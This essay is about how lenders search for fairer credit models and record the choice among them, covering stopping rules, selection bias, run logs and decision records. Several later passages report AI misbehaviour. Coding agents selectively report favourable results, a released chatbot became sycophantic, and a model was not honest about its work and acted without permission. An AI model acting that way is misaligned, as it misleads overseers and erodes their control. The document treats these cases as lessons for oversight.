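A reader with such a list can calculate the approval ratio of nearly every small tree that fits the data about as well as the best one. If none has a ratio above 0.86, the lender had almost no fairer option of that kind. But this conclusion holds only for trees of that depth, built from those inputs and fitted to those data. A deeper tree, or one with an additional input, might be fairer. No one can yet make such a list for the large ensembles of trees that many lenders use.

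The usual alternative is to sample models by training many with different random seeds or on different resamples of the data, but this can miss most of the Rashomon set. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues ran a fast tree-building method on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS had run, and it found few or none of the trees in the estimated set. A reader can use a sample to estimate what more of the same training would produce, but not how fair the fairest model is.

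In a directed search, the developer makes fairness part of the search, for instance by penalising unequal approval rates during training. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared the fairest member of the Rashomon set with members drawn at random. They treated a model simply as a list of decisions, one per person. If p is a person's chance of a good outcome, the most accurate decision is to approve whenever p is above 0.5. Reversing one decision among N people lowers expected accuracy by

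|2p − 1| / N

Reversing the decision for someone with p = 0.52 lowers expected accuracy by 0.04/N, while for someone with p = 0.95 it lowers it by 0.90/N, more than 20 times as much. The algorithm therefore reverses the decisions that narrow the gap between two groups with the least loss of accuracy, until it has closed the gap or used up the tolerance.

On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the algorithm closed the gap between men and women in favourable decisions while losing 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Random members of the set did much worse. Even with a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest of 40 would cut the gap by only 46%. On a health dataset, a loss of half a point was again enough for the algorithm to close the gap, while sampling from the whole set achieved little. On Adult, a public dataset about incomes, closing the gap required a loss of slightly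 more than 2 points.

These figures show how much room there is in principle, because the set that Dai and colleagues searched includes lists of decisions that no ordinary training method would produce. Closing the gap also changed whose decisions depended on the choice of model. On German Credit, the fairest model reversed the decisions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for randomly chosen models from the set. The women's reversals turned refusals into approvals, but whether these women got loans would still depend on which of the near-equal models the lender chose.

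A directed search that finds a fairer model shows that one existed, but a search that finds nothing shows only that this method failed, unless the method is proven to find the optimum. Directed search also raises legal questions, because legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may use group membership to reduce disparities, as Dai and colleagues note. Sampling avoids part of this problem because the developer needs group membership only to compare finished models.

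*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less demanding minimum for lenders with few resources: comparing different families of model before tuning any of them. Allegheny County's developers made such a comparison when they tested LASSO against random forests and XGBoost. This approach takes few resources, but it leaves most of each family unexplored.

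### How much search is enough

How hard a firm searches for alternative models can matter in US law. Under disparate impact law, people can challenge a policy that never mentions race or sex but still approves one group less often. The firm can answer that the policy serves a business need, but the challenger can still win by producing an alternative that meets that need equally well with a smaller gap. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black and colleagues argue that the firm should have to search for such alternatives itself before deploying a model. Developers already train and compare many models, while a refused applicant rarely has the data, money or computing power to do so.

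A firm would have to take reasonable steps, but not every possible step. What is reasonable would depend on the cost, established good practice and the size of the disparity. The firm could not object that it had already spent money on a model it should never have built. It would also have to document when it stopped searching and why it thought it had done enough.

Searching for alternative models afterwards works less well, as the online lender Upstart's experience shows. In December 2020 Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model. By the time the monitor reported viable alternatives, in September 2022, Upstart had already replaced the model. The two sides then disagreed about how to tell whether an alternative performs comparably, and never resolved the disagreement.

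The legal basis for a duty to search has since weakened for many loans. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the federal law against credit discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of that law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the change to matter most for products such as credit cards, car finance and unsecured loans, because mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Whatever the law requires, any lender that says it found no fairer model should be able to show how thoroughly it searched.

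The main objection to a duty to search is that the search would never end, because the next model might always be fairer. Black and colleagues cite a case in which FairPlay, a company that tests lending models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. A lender that stopped at 100 could have honestly reported that it had found none.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) answers part of this objection. It proves that finding the least discriminatory algorithm is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But it also proves that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the optimum as it liked. The firm does not need the exact optimum if the legal test is only whether an alternative is significantly better. This is a good reply to the claim that the task is impossible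 in principle, but no lender has full information about its applicants, and the proof does not establish how many models a lender should train.

### A rule for stopping

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to decide. The method applies to repeated training with some random element.

1. Fix the training procedure and a minimum accuracy. If a model falls below the minimum, discard it and train another.
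2. Set γ, the smallest expected reduction in the approval gap that would justify training one more model. It equals the cost of training a model divided by the value of a one-unit reduction in the gap. Set δ, the acceptable risk of stopping too early, at say 5%.
3. Train a model, measure the gap between the groups' approval rates on data not used in training, and note the smallest gap so far, u.
4. After t models (from the second onwards), calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than u:

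p_t = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

5. Multiply p_t by u, since the gap cannot shrink by more than its whole size. If the result is below γ, stop. Otherwise return to step 3.

M3 approves 60% of the more favoured group and 51.6% of the other, a gap of 8.4 points. Suppose the lender has fixed its minimum AUC at 0.782 and M3 has the smallest gap among 40 models that reach it. Then p_t is 15.7%, and the next model will reduce the gap by at most 1.3 points on average. If the lender thinks another model is worth training only for an expected reduction of at least half a point, it should stop by about 130 models. Finding a smaller gap along the way would let it stop sooner.

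The limit is cautious. If the models are independent draws, the chance that the 41st beats the previous 40 is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. The 15.7% figure is higher because it has to hold with 95% confidence whenever the lender stops, even if it checks after every model. A lender willing to assume that fairer models are at least as rare as less fair ones can halve the expected improvement, and would then stop after 57 models.

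Hays and colleagues tested the method on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models of three common kinds. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. The stopping rule generally led to training tens more models than necessary, and the excess was larger with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

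The extra training cost only about $0.00004 per model, but each model was trained on a sample drawn from just 3,000 records, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands or more. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less and cost more, and both would reduce the number of models worth training.

The guarantee covers only more draws from the same procedure. A lender that stops after 130 sets of boosted trees has learned nothing about what a new source of income data would do. The guarantee also does not cover a search in which earlier results guide later attempts. Choosing γ requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth. If the log lists the models in the order the lender trained them, a reader can use the stopping point to estimate how much the lender valued reducing the gap further.

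An auditor can test whether any better model exists, instead of asking whether to continue a search. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops such a test for finite data. Its null hypothesis is that no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the lender's model, and better on at least one of these measures. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the lender missed a better model, but failing to reject it may only mean that the auditor had too little data.

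### Models that qualify by luck

A search also creates a statistical problem, because the lender only estimates each model's approval ratio. Suppose its test set has 10,000 past applicants. M2 would approve 3,600 of the 6,000 in the more favoured group, or 60%, and 1,944 of the 4,000 in the other, or 48.6%. The ratio is 0.81, but another 10,000 applicants would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

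√( (1 − 0.600)/3,600 + (1 − 0.486)/1,944 ) ≈ 0.0194

Dividing and multiplying 0.81 by e^(1.96 × 0.0194) gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.84. This interval includes the floor of 0.80, so it is uncertain whether M2 belongs in the feasible set. If M1 and M3 also approve 60% of the more favoured group, M1 clearly fails, with an interval of about 0.71 to 0.77, and M3 clearly passes, with an interval of about 0.83 to 0.89.

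It is uncertain whether M2 qualifies, but this lender's rule selects M3 either way. If the rule instead selected the most profitable qualifying model, the choice would depend on whether M2 qualifies. The lender would need about 95,000 applicants to narrow M2's interval to 0.01 on either side.

The more models the lender tests, the more likely it is that one of them passes by luck. A model with a true ratio of 0.78 would score at least 0.80 on this test set about 10% of the time. If the lender tests 40 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

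1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 0.985

or about 98%. On average, four would pass, and the highest measured ratio would be about 0.81, the same as M2's. Someone who sees only the feasible set cannot tell whether M2 is a sound model or the luckiest of 40 unsound ones.

In practice, the errors are correlated, because the lender measures every model on the same applicants. If the 4,000 people in the less favoured group include unusually many strong applicants, every model's ratio rises. If all 40 models made identical decisions, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes would fall to 10%. If the errors were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of models, the chance would be about 37%. The more the models differ, the more likely the lender is to find one that is really fairer, but the risk of finding one that looks fairer only because of measurement error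 also rises.

Laufer and colleagues measured how often the model that looks fairest on one set of data is also the fairest on another. They repeatedly drew 100 models, picked the one with the smallest fairness gap on the first set, and checked all 100 on the second. On the Adult data, the pick was still the fairest 73% of the time with decision trees and 30% of the time with random forests that differed only in their seeds. On the much smaller German Credit data, the figure was between 0.4% and 1.75%, depending on the model, compared with 1% for a random pick.

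A lender that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish firms for this. Luck can also mislead critics who look for alternatives after the fact. With enough freedom, someone could build a model that makes no errors on the lender's old data and has no gap on its new data, yet is useless for the next applicant. To judge the lender fairly, a reader needs the results the lender had when it chose.

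### Fresh data and corrected intervals

The simplest remedy is to choose a model on one set of applicants and measure it again on another. A model with a true ratio of 0.78 would have only about a 10% chance of meeting the floor a second time. But if the lender retests four such models and accepts any that pass, the chance that at least one passes goes back up to 34%, assuming independent errors. Fresh data therefore work best when the lender has already settled on one model. Retesting would also wrongly reject a model with a true ratio of 0.81 about a quarter of the time.

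The lender can use last month's applications as fresh data for the approval ratio, but it has to wait to see who repays before it can calculate AUC and profit on them.

If the lender has no fresh data, it can select models on one part of its existing data and measure them on the other. Or it can use all the data for both and widen the intervals to allow for the selection. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares the two approaches for measures that vary from case to case, such as the loss on each loan. Both keep the expected share of intervals that miss the truth below a chosen level. Splitting leaves fewer cases for measuring the models, while reusing the data requires wider intervals as the lender keeps a smaller share of its models.

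If a lender decides in advance to keep 5 of 40 models, with a 5% error level, then by their formula reusing the data gives narrower intervals than splitting it only when the split would leave less than about 42% of the data for measurement. An even split leaves 50%, so the lender should split. If it kept all 40 models, the threshold would be about 57%, and reuse would be better than an even split. The correction works even if nobody knows how the analysts selected the models, but it requires the number of models they started with, so a lender that has deleted its failed attempts can no longer calculate it.

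The problem takes another form when a vendor claims that its system can meet a standard under some permitted setting but doesn't name the setting. To refute the claim, an auditor must show that every permitted setting fails. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study systems that decide some cases and leave the rest to people, where the vendor may choose up to K score ranges in which the system decides. When K is large and the shortfall from the standard is small, the number of test cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to K, and halving the shortfall roughly quadruples that number. The auditor needs far fewer test cases if the vendor names one setting in advance.

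### The log of rejected models

All of these checks depend on what the lender kept. A few lines of its log might look like this.

| Run | Change | Seed | Outcome | AUC | Approval ratio | Profit per 1,000 ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Boosted trees, all inputs | 7 | Finalist M1 | 0.792 | 0.74 | 118 |
| 32 | None | 8 | Dropped: worse than M2 on every measure | 0.788 | 0.77 | 114 |
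| 33 | ZIP code removed | 7 | Crashed: missing column | – | – | – |
| 34 | Run 33 repeated after a fix | 7 | Finalist M3 | 0.786 | 0.86 | 112 |

Run 32 matters even though nobody would choose that model, because it counts towards the number of attempts and shows that a new seed alone moved the approval ratio by 0.03. The crash in run 33 explains why the lender trained the next model. If an analyst had stopped that run because its early results looked bad, the log should record that as a rejection rather than a crash.

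Besides the runs themselves, the lender should keep:

- The search plan, with the kinds of model, inputs and ranges of settings it meant to try, its budget and its rule for stopping. Without the plan, a reader cannot tell a search that ended on schedule from one that ended when someone liked the result.
- The exact versions of the training and test data, including how the lender assigned applicants to groups. As Black and colleagues point out, US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race outside mortgages, so a lender may have to infer it, and a different method of inference could change every approval ratio.
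- The settings, software versions and random seeds for each run, so that someone else can train the model again.
- Every measure in the contract for every model that finished, including the rejected ones. If the log gave only AUC for M4, nobody could see that the lender had turned down a ratio of 0.90.
- The model files, where storage allows, because a later reader may care about a measure that the lender never calculated.

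As of 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) can carry out such searches with little supervision, and their designers differ in which records they keep. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) describes an agent that searches for ways to train models on data held in separate places. The agent logs every candidate as kept, discarded or crashed, with its score, running time and budget, and stores its own instructions and selected code changes with the log. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents record each abandoned direction, the change in performance and the reason for rejecting it.

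*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a paper on medical models, instructs its agent to log each run but to undo the code change and delete the saved model if the result is worse on one main measure. If a lender ran its search this way with AUC as the main measure, its agent could delete a model like M4 before anyone had calculated its approval ratio.

An agent also reads each result before deciding what to try next, so the guarantee from Hays and colleagues does not apply to its search. It may choose which results to report, too. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to pick out favourable results in one setting but did so in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper offers a method, selective replay, for detecting such selection and correcting the statistics. A lender that uses an agent should therefore have separate software log each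 run as it happens rather than rely on the agent's summary, although an auditor would still need to check that the log is complete.

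## Writing down the choice, the reasons and the dissent

The lender's log records that run 34 produced M3, with an approval ratio of 0.86, and that M4 reached 0.90, but not why the lender now uses M3 rather than M4 to score applicants. To understand that choice, a reader needs the rule, the reasons for it and the name of the person who applied it, none of which a training run produces. Organisations tend to keep the evidence for a decision and the outcome, but not a record of how they got from one to the other.

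In *Record Sufficiency*, the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes argues that a record of a decision must answer ten questions to serve its four uses: explaining the decision, bounding it (seeing how far to rely on it), re-deriving it and challenging it.

| Question | Uses that depend on the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone propose, and who proposed it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
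| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
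| 9. Can someone derive the decision again, and which parts can nobody repeat? | Re-derive |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

Brandes defends each question by imagining a record that lacks only that answer and asking which use of the record would fail. Without an answer to question 7, for instance, someone who reads that the lender "approved" M3 may assume that M3 is fair in every sense. Brandes concedes that other lists of questions are possible.

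Question 2 also separates decisions from ordinary events. Choosing M3 over M4 was a decision because it took judgement. Run 33's crash over a missing column involved no judgement, so a line in the log is enough to record it.

### The lender's contract for M3

The lender's contract has the seven fields of any selection contract and seven more that cover the rest of the ten questions.

| Field | Entry | Question |
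|---|---|---|
| Date | The board fixed the thresholds and rule on 1 September 2026. The last test result came in on 21 September. The lender made the choice and this entry on 23 September. | – |
| Proposal | The analytics team proposes M3 for scoring applications for unsecured personal loans. | 1 |
| Criteria | AUC, approval ratio and profit, all measured on the same 10,000 past applicants. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 16.7%. | 3 |
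| Thresholds | AUC no more than 0.010 below the best model in the pool, which puts the limit at 0.782. Approval ratio of at least 0.80. | 5 |
| Qualifying models | The log lists 47 runs. One crashed, and the other 46 models are the candidate pool. M2 and M3 are the feasible set, though M2 may have passed by luck. | 3, 5 |
| Selection rule | Take the feasible model with the highest approval ratio. M3 has 0.86 and M2 has 0.81. | 5 |
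| Reasons | The board will give up about $10,000 of profit per 1,000 applicants for more equal access, and no more. In tests of the previous model, each 0.001 of AUC was worth about $1,000, hence the limit of 0.010. If no model reached a ratio of 0.80, the board would rather pay for more training. M3 earns $6,000 less than M1 and raises the ratio by 0.12. | 5 |
| Objection | No finalist is best on every criterion. The head of branch lending preferred M4, which has a ratio of 0.90 and misses the AUC limit by 0.001, possibly through sampling error. The approver kept to the limit because the board had set it before anyone saw the results. The board will reconsider the limit before the next search. | 2 |
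| Approver | The chief credit officer, applying the board's rule. | 4 |
| Scope | M3 scores online applications for unsecured personal loans from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. | 6 |
| What the choice does not establish | That M3 treats people who would repay equally, that no fairer model exists, or that M3 is suitable for mortgages or for setting interest rates. | 7 |
| What would reopen it | An approval ratio below 0.80 in any quarter; a change to the cut-off, the inputs or the product; or an error in the test data that alters the feasible set. | 8 |
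| Repeating the choice | Anyone with the log can apply the thresholds and the rule, and should get M3. Nobody can derive the $10,000 limit or the 0.80 floor, which are judgements. | 9 |
| Challenge | A refused applicant can write to the complaints office and argue that the lender had wrong facts about her, broke its rule or ignored a condition for reopening the choice. A regulator can ask the compliance director for the log and the model files. Neither office reports to the chief credit officer. | 10 |

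The conditions for reopening the choice need numerical thresholds. If the condition were "a material deterioration in fairness", the lender could decide each quarter that any decline was not material. Suppose the threshold is a measured ratio of 0.80, and 10,000 people apply in a quarter, in the same mix of groups as the test set. If M3's true ratio is still 0.86, the measured ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance about once in 20,000 quarters. If the true ratio has slipped to 0.78, the measured ratio would fall below 0.80 in about nine quarters out of ten.

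The challenge field is useful only if the complaints office exists and has the authority to act. Brandes notes that a record creates neither a right to challenge a decision nor a procedure for doing so. Even with that right and a procedure, an applicant who thinks the board should give up $15,000 instead of $10,000 has no grounds for complaint under this contract, because the lender followed its rule. She can still cite the contract's figure when she argues for a higher one to the board, a regulator or a newspaper.

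The contract refers to the log instead of reproducing all 47 runs. Partnership on AI warns that companies could hide key information by disclosing a lot of less important material. It also suggests that a page without technical language may suit consumers but would not be enough for an auditor in a high-stakes setting. The lender could send refused applicants a page with the rule, the reasons, the limits and the address of the complaints office, and provide the full contract on request.

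### Reasons that someone can test

Suppose the lender had written only "M3 offers the best balance of fairness and performance" under "Reasons". The sentence would be just as plausible if it named any of the other four finalists. Nobody could show that it is false, because it doesn't say what the lender is balancing or how much of one the lender would give up for the other.

A reader can check the contract entry against the table of finalists and the tests of the previous model. In the table, M3 earns $6,000 less than M1 per 1,000 applicants, and M4 earns $11,000 less, which is over the board's limit. If those tests actually valued each 0.001 of AUC at $500, the board's $10,000 limit would have justified a tolerance of 0.020, and the rule would have selected M5.

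The lender's later decisions are also evidence of what it values. If next year the board gives up $15,000 per 1,000 applicants to shorten the application form, someone can ask why it valued equal access less than a shorter form.

None of these tests can show that $10,000 is the right amount, because choosing the amount is a value judgement. The reasons for such a judgement can still include how much the organisation was willing to pay.

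### What software can check

A lender with many models might want software to reject incomplete contracts. *Record Sufficiency* distinguishes four properties of a record, and software can check only one of them.

- Conformance means that the record has the required structure, that its fields are not empty and that its parts agree with each other. Software can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses. A person has to read them to find out. "Best balance of fairness and performance" fills its field but is not adequate.
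- Fidelity means that what the record contains about the decision is true. Checking this requires evidence from outside the record, such as a second record that the decision-maker doesn't control.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it records can still be wrong. Brandes constructed an example of a system that flags changes made to clinical trials after enrolment has begun. The system wrongly flagged a change made before the study had started, but the record was truthful and included both dates, so a reader who applied the rule again would find the mistake. Similarly, if the lender had installed M4 and recorded its AUC of 0.781 beside a limit of 0.782, anyone could see the error. European Union courts make a similar distinction, treating inadequate reasons as a separate defect from an unlawful decision.

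Brandes tested which defects a schema, a machine-readable template for records, could catch. Brandes took three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial, and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. Validation against the schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had an emptied field, lacked a field specific to their subject or contradicted themselves. Brandes also cut each record down to the emptiest version the schema allowed, which left blank all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions.

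Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but this is weak evidence because Brandes wrote the schema, the records and the checks, and also chose the defects. The detection rates therefore don't show how many faults the checks would find in real records. The near-empty record is better evidence, because one example is enough to prove that a valid record can be useless. A record that passes all four checks can also be useless. The example records supplied with the schema passed all four, although they covered five different subjects and all gave the same generic instructions for challenging a decision.

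Real records had similar faults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and a public database holds billions of these statements. Brandes examined 25, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item broke the cited rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. In the one statement that passed both readings, the platform explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. Another statement had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

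None of the 25 included a way to challenge the decision, partly because the database has no field for it and the law instead requires that information in the notice to the affected user.

The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from one day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder did. Brandes also adopted the stricter reading after seeing about half of the statements, and has not tested whether people understand or challenge decisions better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one. Even so, the statements point to a risk for any lender that makes "Reasons" a required field and leaves the rest to software. Someone outside the analytics team should read each contract before the approver signs it, and send it back if the reasons would fit another model equally well.

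### Objections that lost

A careful reader can still miss a false record. Brandes rewrote one of the invented records so that a split vote looked unanimous. The altered record passed every check, and its answers were specific enough to use. Only a comparison with another record, such as the voting system's own log, would have exposed the change.

If the lender deleted its "Objection" field, the choice of M3 would look uncontested. A later reader would rely on the model more than she should, and might not notice that a difference of 0.001 in AUC had decided the outcome.

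An objection may also be the only evidence of a problem that nobody measured. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

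The model generally did well on OpenAI's test datasets, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective reports alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

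OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. In the terms of a selection contract, the company had stated a value without attaching a criterion. The testers' reports came closest to measuring sycophancy, but the company's process gave them no fixed weight.

The surviving accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a more specific warning, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of the team responsible for the chatbot's tone told the reporters that the team had said the new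 version felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But warnings about tone and sycophancy would have given the person approving the release different reasons to wait. A dated entry quoting the testers' objection and the approver's answer would have shown which warning OpenAI overruled.

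The testers' warning looks more reliable in hindsight than it could have at the time. They may have had similar doubts about earlier versions that caused no trouble, and a company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very little. This is a good reason to record every overruled objection, including those that prove unfounded. OpenAI could then count how often such warnings had preceded a real problem and weigh the next one accordingly. The lender could do the same with objections from its head of branch lending.

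After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour such as deception, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later dropped a release planned for October 2026. The model was less prone to laziness than before, but it was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding laziness. She gave no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much dishonesty OpenAI would have accepted in exchange for a more diligent model.

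### Why later reasons do not count

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the release, when it already knew how the decision had turned out. Courts face the same difficulty when a government agency defends an old decision with new arguments. US courts judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan on condition that they gave up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, and it justified this by citing earlier court decisions about people in positions of trust. The Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases.

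The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court held that it had to judge the order by what the Commission did, "not by what it might have done". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Commission could have reached the same result on other grounds.

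In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to the decision to end DACA, a programme that gave people brought to the country as children protection from deportation and permission to work. The acting head of the department had ended it in September 2017, giving only one reason, that it was illegal. Nine months later her successor added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it. The Court refused to consider these additions. The department could explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but it could not add new reasons to the old decision.

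The Court gave three justifications. People affected by a decision can respond in time only if they know the real grounds for it. The public can be more confident that the reasons were not just chosen for convenience in a lawsuit. And critics do not have to refute one reason only to be given another. All three apply to a refused applicant trying to find out why the lender preferred M3 to M4.

The decision is also relevant to rejected alternatives. The department could have kept the protection from deportation and ended only the benefits, such as permission to work. The government argued that there were good reasons to treat the two together. The Court answered that even a valid reason would not establish that the department had considered separating them. Likewise, if the lender thinks of a good argument against M4 next year, that will not show that anyone considered M4 this year.

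Judges have disagreed about how burdensome the rule is. Justice Black, dissenting in 1943, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear and feared that demands for detailed findings would trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". In 2020 the government, with support from Justice Kavanaugh, argued that requiring a new decision before considering the new reasons was a useless formality. Black's worry would be serious if every choice of model needed a long essay, but the lender's contract fits on two or three pages, and most of it is information the lender needed anyway. Requiring a new decision is also useful because it gives people another chance to object.

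This rule binds federal agencies but not private lenders, whose duties to keep records come from other laws. A lender can adopt it as a policy. Suppose that after a year M3's borrowers have defaulted less often than expected. Under the policy, the lender must not add this to its original reasons for choosing M3, because it didn't know about the lower default rate when it chose. It may add a dated note explaining how the board arrived at $10,000. It may also write a new contract that cites the lower default rate as a reason to keep M3, leaving the old contract unchanged. Readers would still need some way to check the dates, because the lender could have typed any date.

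## Protecting the record against later changes

The contract for M3 gives 1 September 2026 as the day the board fixed its rule, three weeks before the last test result came in. The contract could read the same if the board had set the tolerance on 22 September, after noticing that 0.010 excluded M4 and 0.015 would select it. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence of the order of events that the lender could not have made up afterwards. She also needs evidence of the record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since the lender made them.

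### The order of events

The lender should take five steps, in this order:

1. Fix the rule. On 1 September the board sets the criteria, thresholds and selection rule, and names the data on which the lender will measure every model.
2. Run the search. By 21 September the analysts have logged 47 runs.
3. Apply the rule. On 23 September the thresholds leave M2 and M3, and the rule selects M3.
4. Seal the choice. The same day the lender fixes the contract, the log and the M3 model file in a way that would expose any later change.
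5. Open the final test data. The lender measures M3 once, on past applicants whose records nobody used in the search.

If the lender opens the final test data before sealing its choice, it can drop M3 after seeing a poor result and install M2 instead. The contract should state in advance what happens if M3's approval ratio on the final data is below 0.80. Testing M2 on the same data would give a second model the chance to pass by luck, so a new search with new test data is safer.

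Teusch and Keszöcze (2026), in *Freeze, Validate, Report*, followed this order for a different kind of choice, where to put 200 transport stations in a city. They used records of taxi trips in Porto and ride-hail trips in Chicago, and produced one plan with each of seven methods. For every trip, they added the distance from its start to the nearest station and the distance from its end to the nearest station. They also sorted trips into four groups by the wealth or hardship of the area where they began.

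The selection rule chose the plan with the shortest 90th-percentile distance for the worst-served group, the distance that nine in ten of that group's trips do not exceed. Four other measures could break ties in a strict order, starting with the 90th percentile for all trips. The program then saved the decision with a short code computed from it, and only afterwards loaded the test data. It evaluated the chosen plan once and never calculated test results for the other six, so nobody could switch to one that did better.

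In Porto the chosen plan had a worst-group distance of 885 metres at selection and 872 metres on the test data. In Chicago the chosen plan won by only 22 metres, and it was 95 metres worse than the runner-up on the 90th percentile for all trips. When Teusch and Keszöcze resampled the Chicago trips, the difference between the two plans ranged from 111 metres in favour of the chosen plan to 229 metres against it. A rule fixed in advance can therefore still select a plan because of noise. Teusch and Keszöcze recommend that future contracts include a provision for near-ties, but they did not add one to their own rule after seeing the results.

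The contract has to fix the inputs as well as the rule. Doubling the number of candidate sites from 300 to 600 changed the chosen plan in both cities. Teusch and Keszöcze also give a small example in which two neighbourhoods are 0 and 1,000 metres from a station under one plan, and 400 and 500 metres under another. The second plan has the shorter average distance, 450 metres against 500. But an analyst who kept only the best-served neighbourhood under each plan would report 0 and 400, and choose the first. The lender would make the same mistake if it dropped the applicants that were hardest for each model to score, because each model would then be tested on different applicants.

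Teusch and Keszöcze acknowledge that their program wrote both the code and the log, and that they neither registered the plan publicly nor obtained a timestamp from anyone else. Readers therefore have only the researchers' word for the order of events.

### Hashes and commitments

The short code is a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result. The SHA-256 hash of the single character "3" begins 4e074085, and the hash of "4" begins 4b227777. If the lender gives an auditor the hash of its contract on 1 September and the contract a year later, she can recalculate the hash and check whether the two match.

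A bare hash does not keep a short message secret. If the lender published the hash of "3" to record that it had chosen M3, a competitor could hash the numbers 1 to 5 and find the match. A full contract is longer, but someone who knew the template could still try every plausible tolerance and floor. The lender can prevent this with a commitment:

c = SHA-256(contract, r)

Here r is a long random number. The lender publishes c at once and keeps the contract and r private. To open the commitment, the lender reveals both, and anyone can then recompute c. *ZKPROV* (2025) summarises the usual definition, in which a commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about the contract, and binding if the lender cannot feasibly find a different contract that produces the same c. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a provider can commit to its training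 data in this way without publishing the data.

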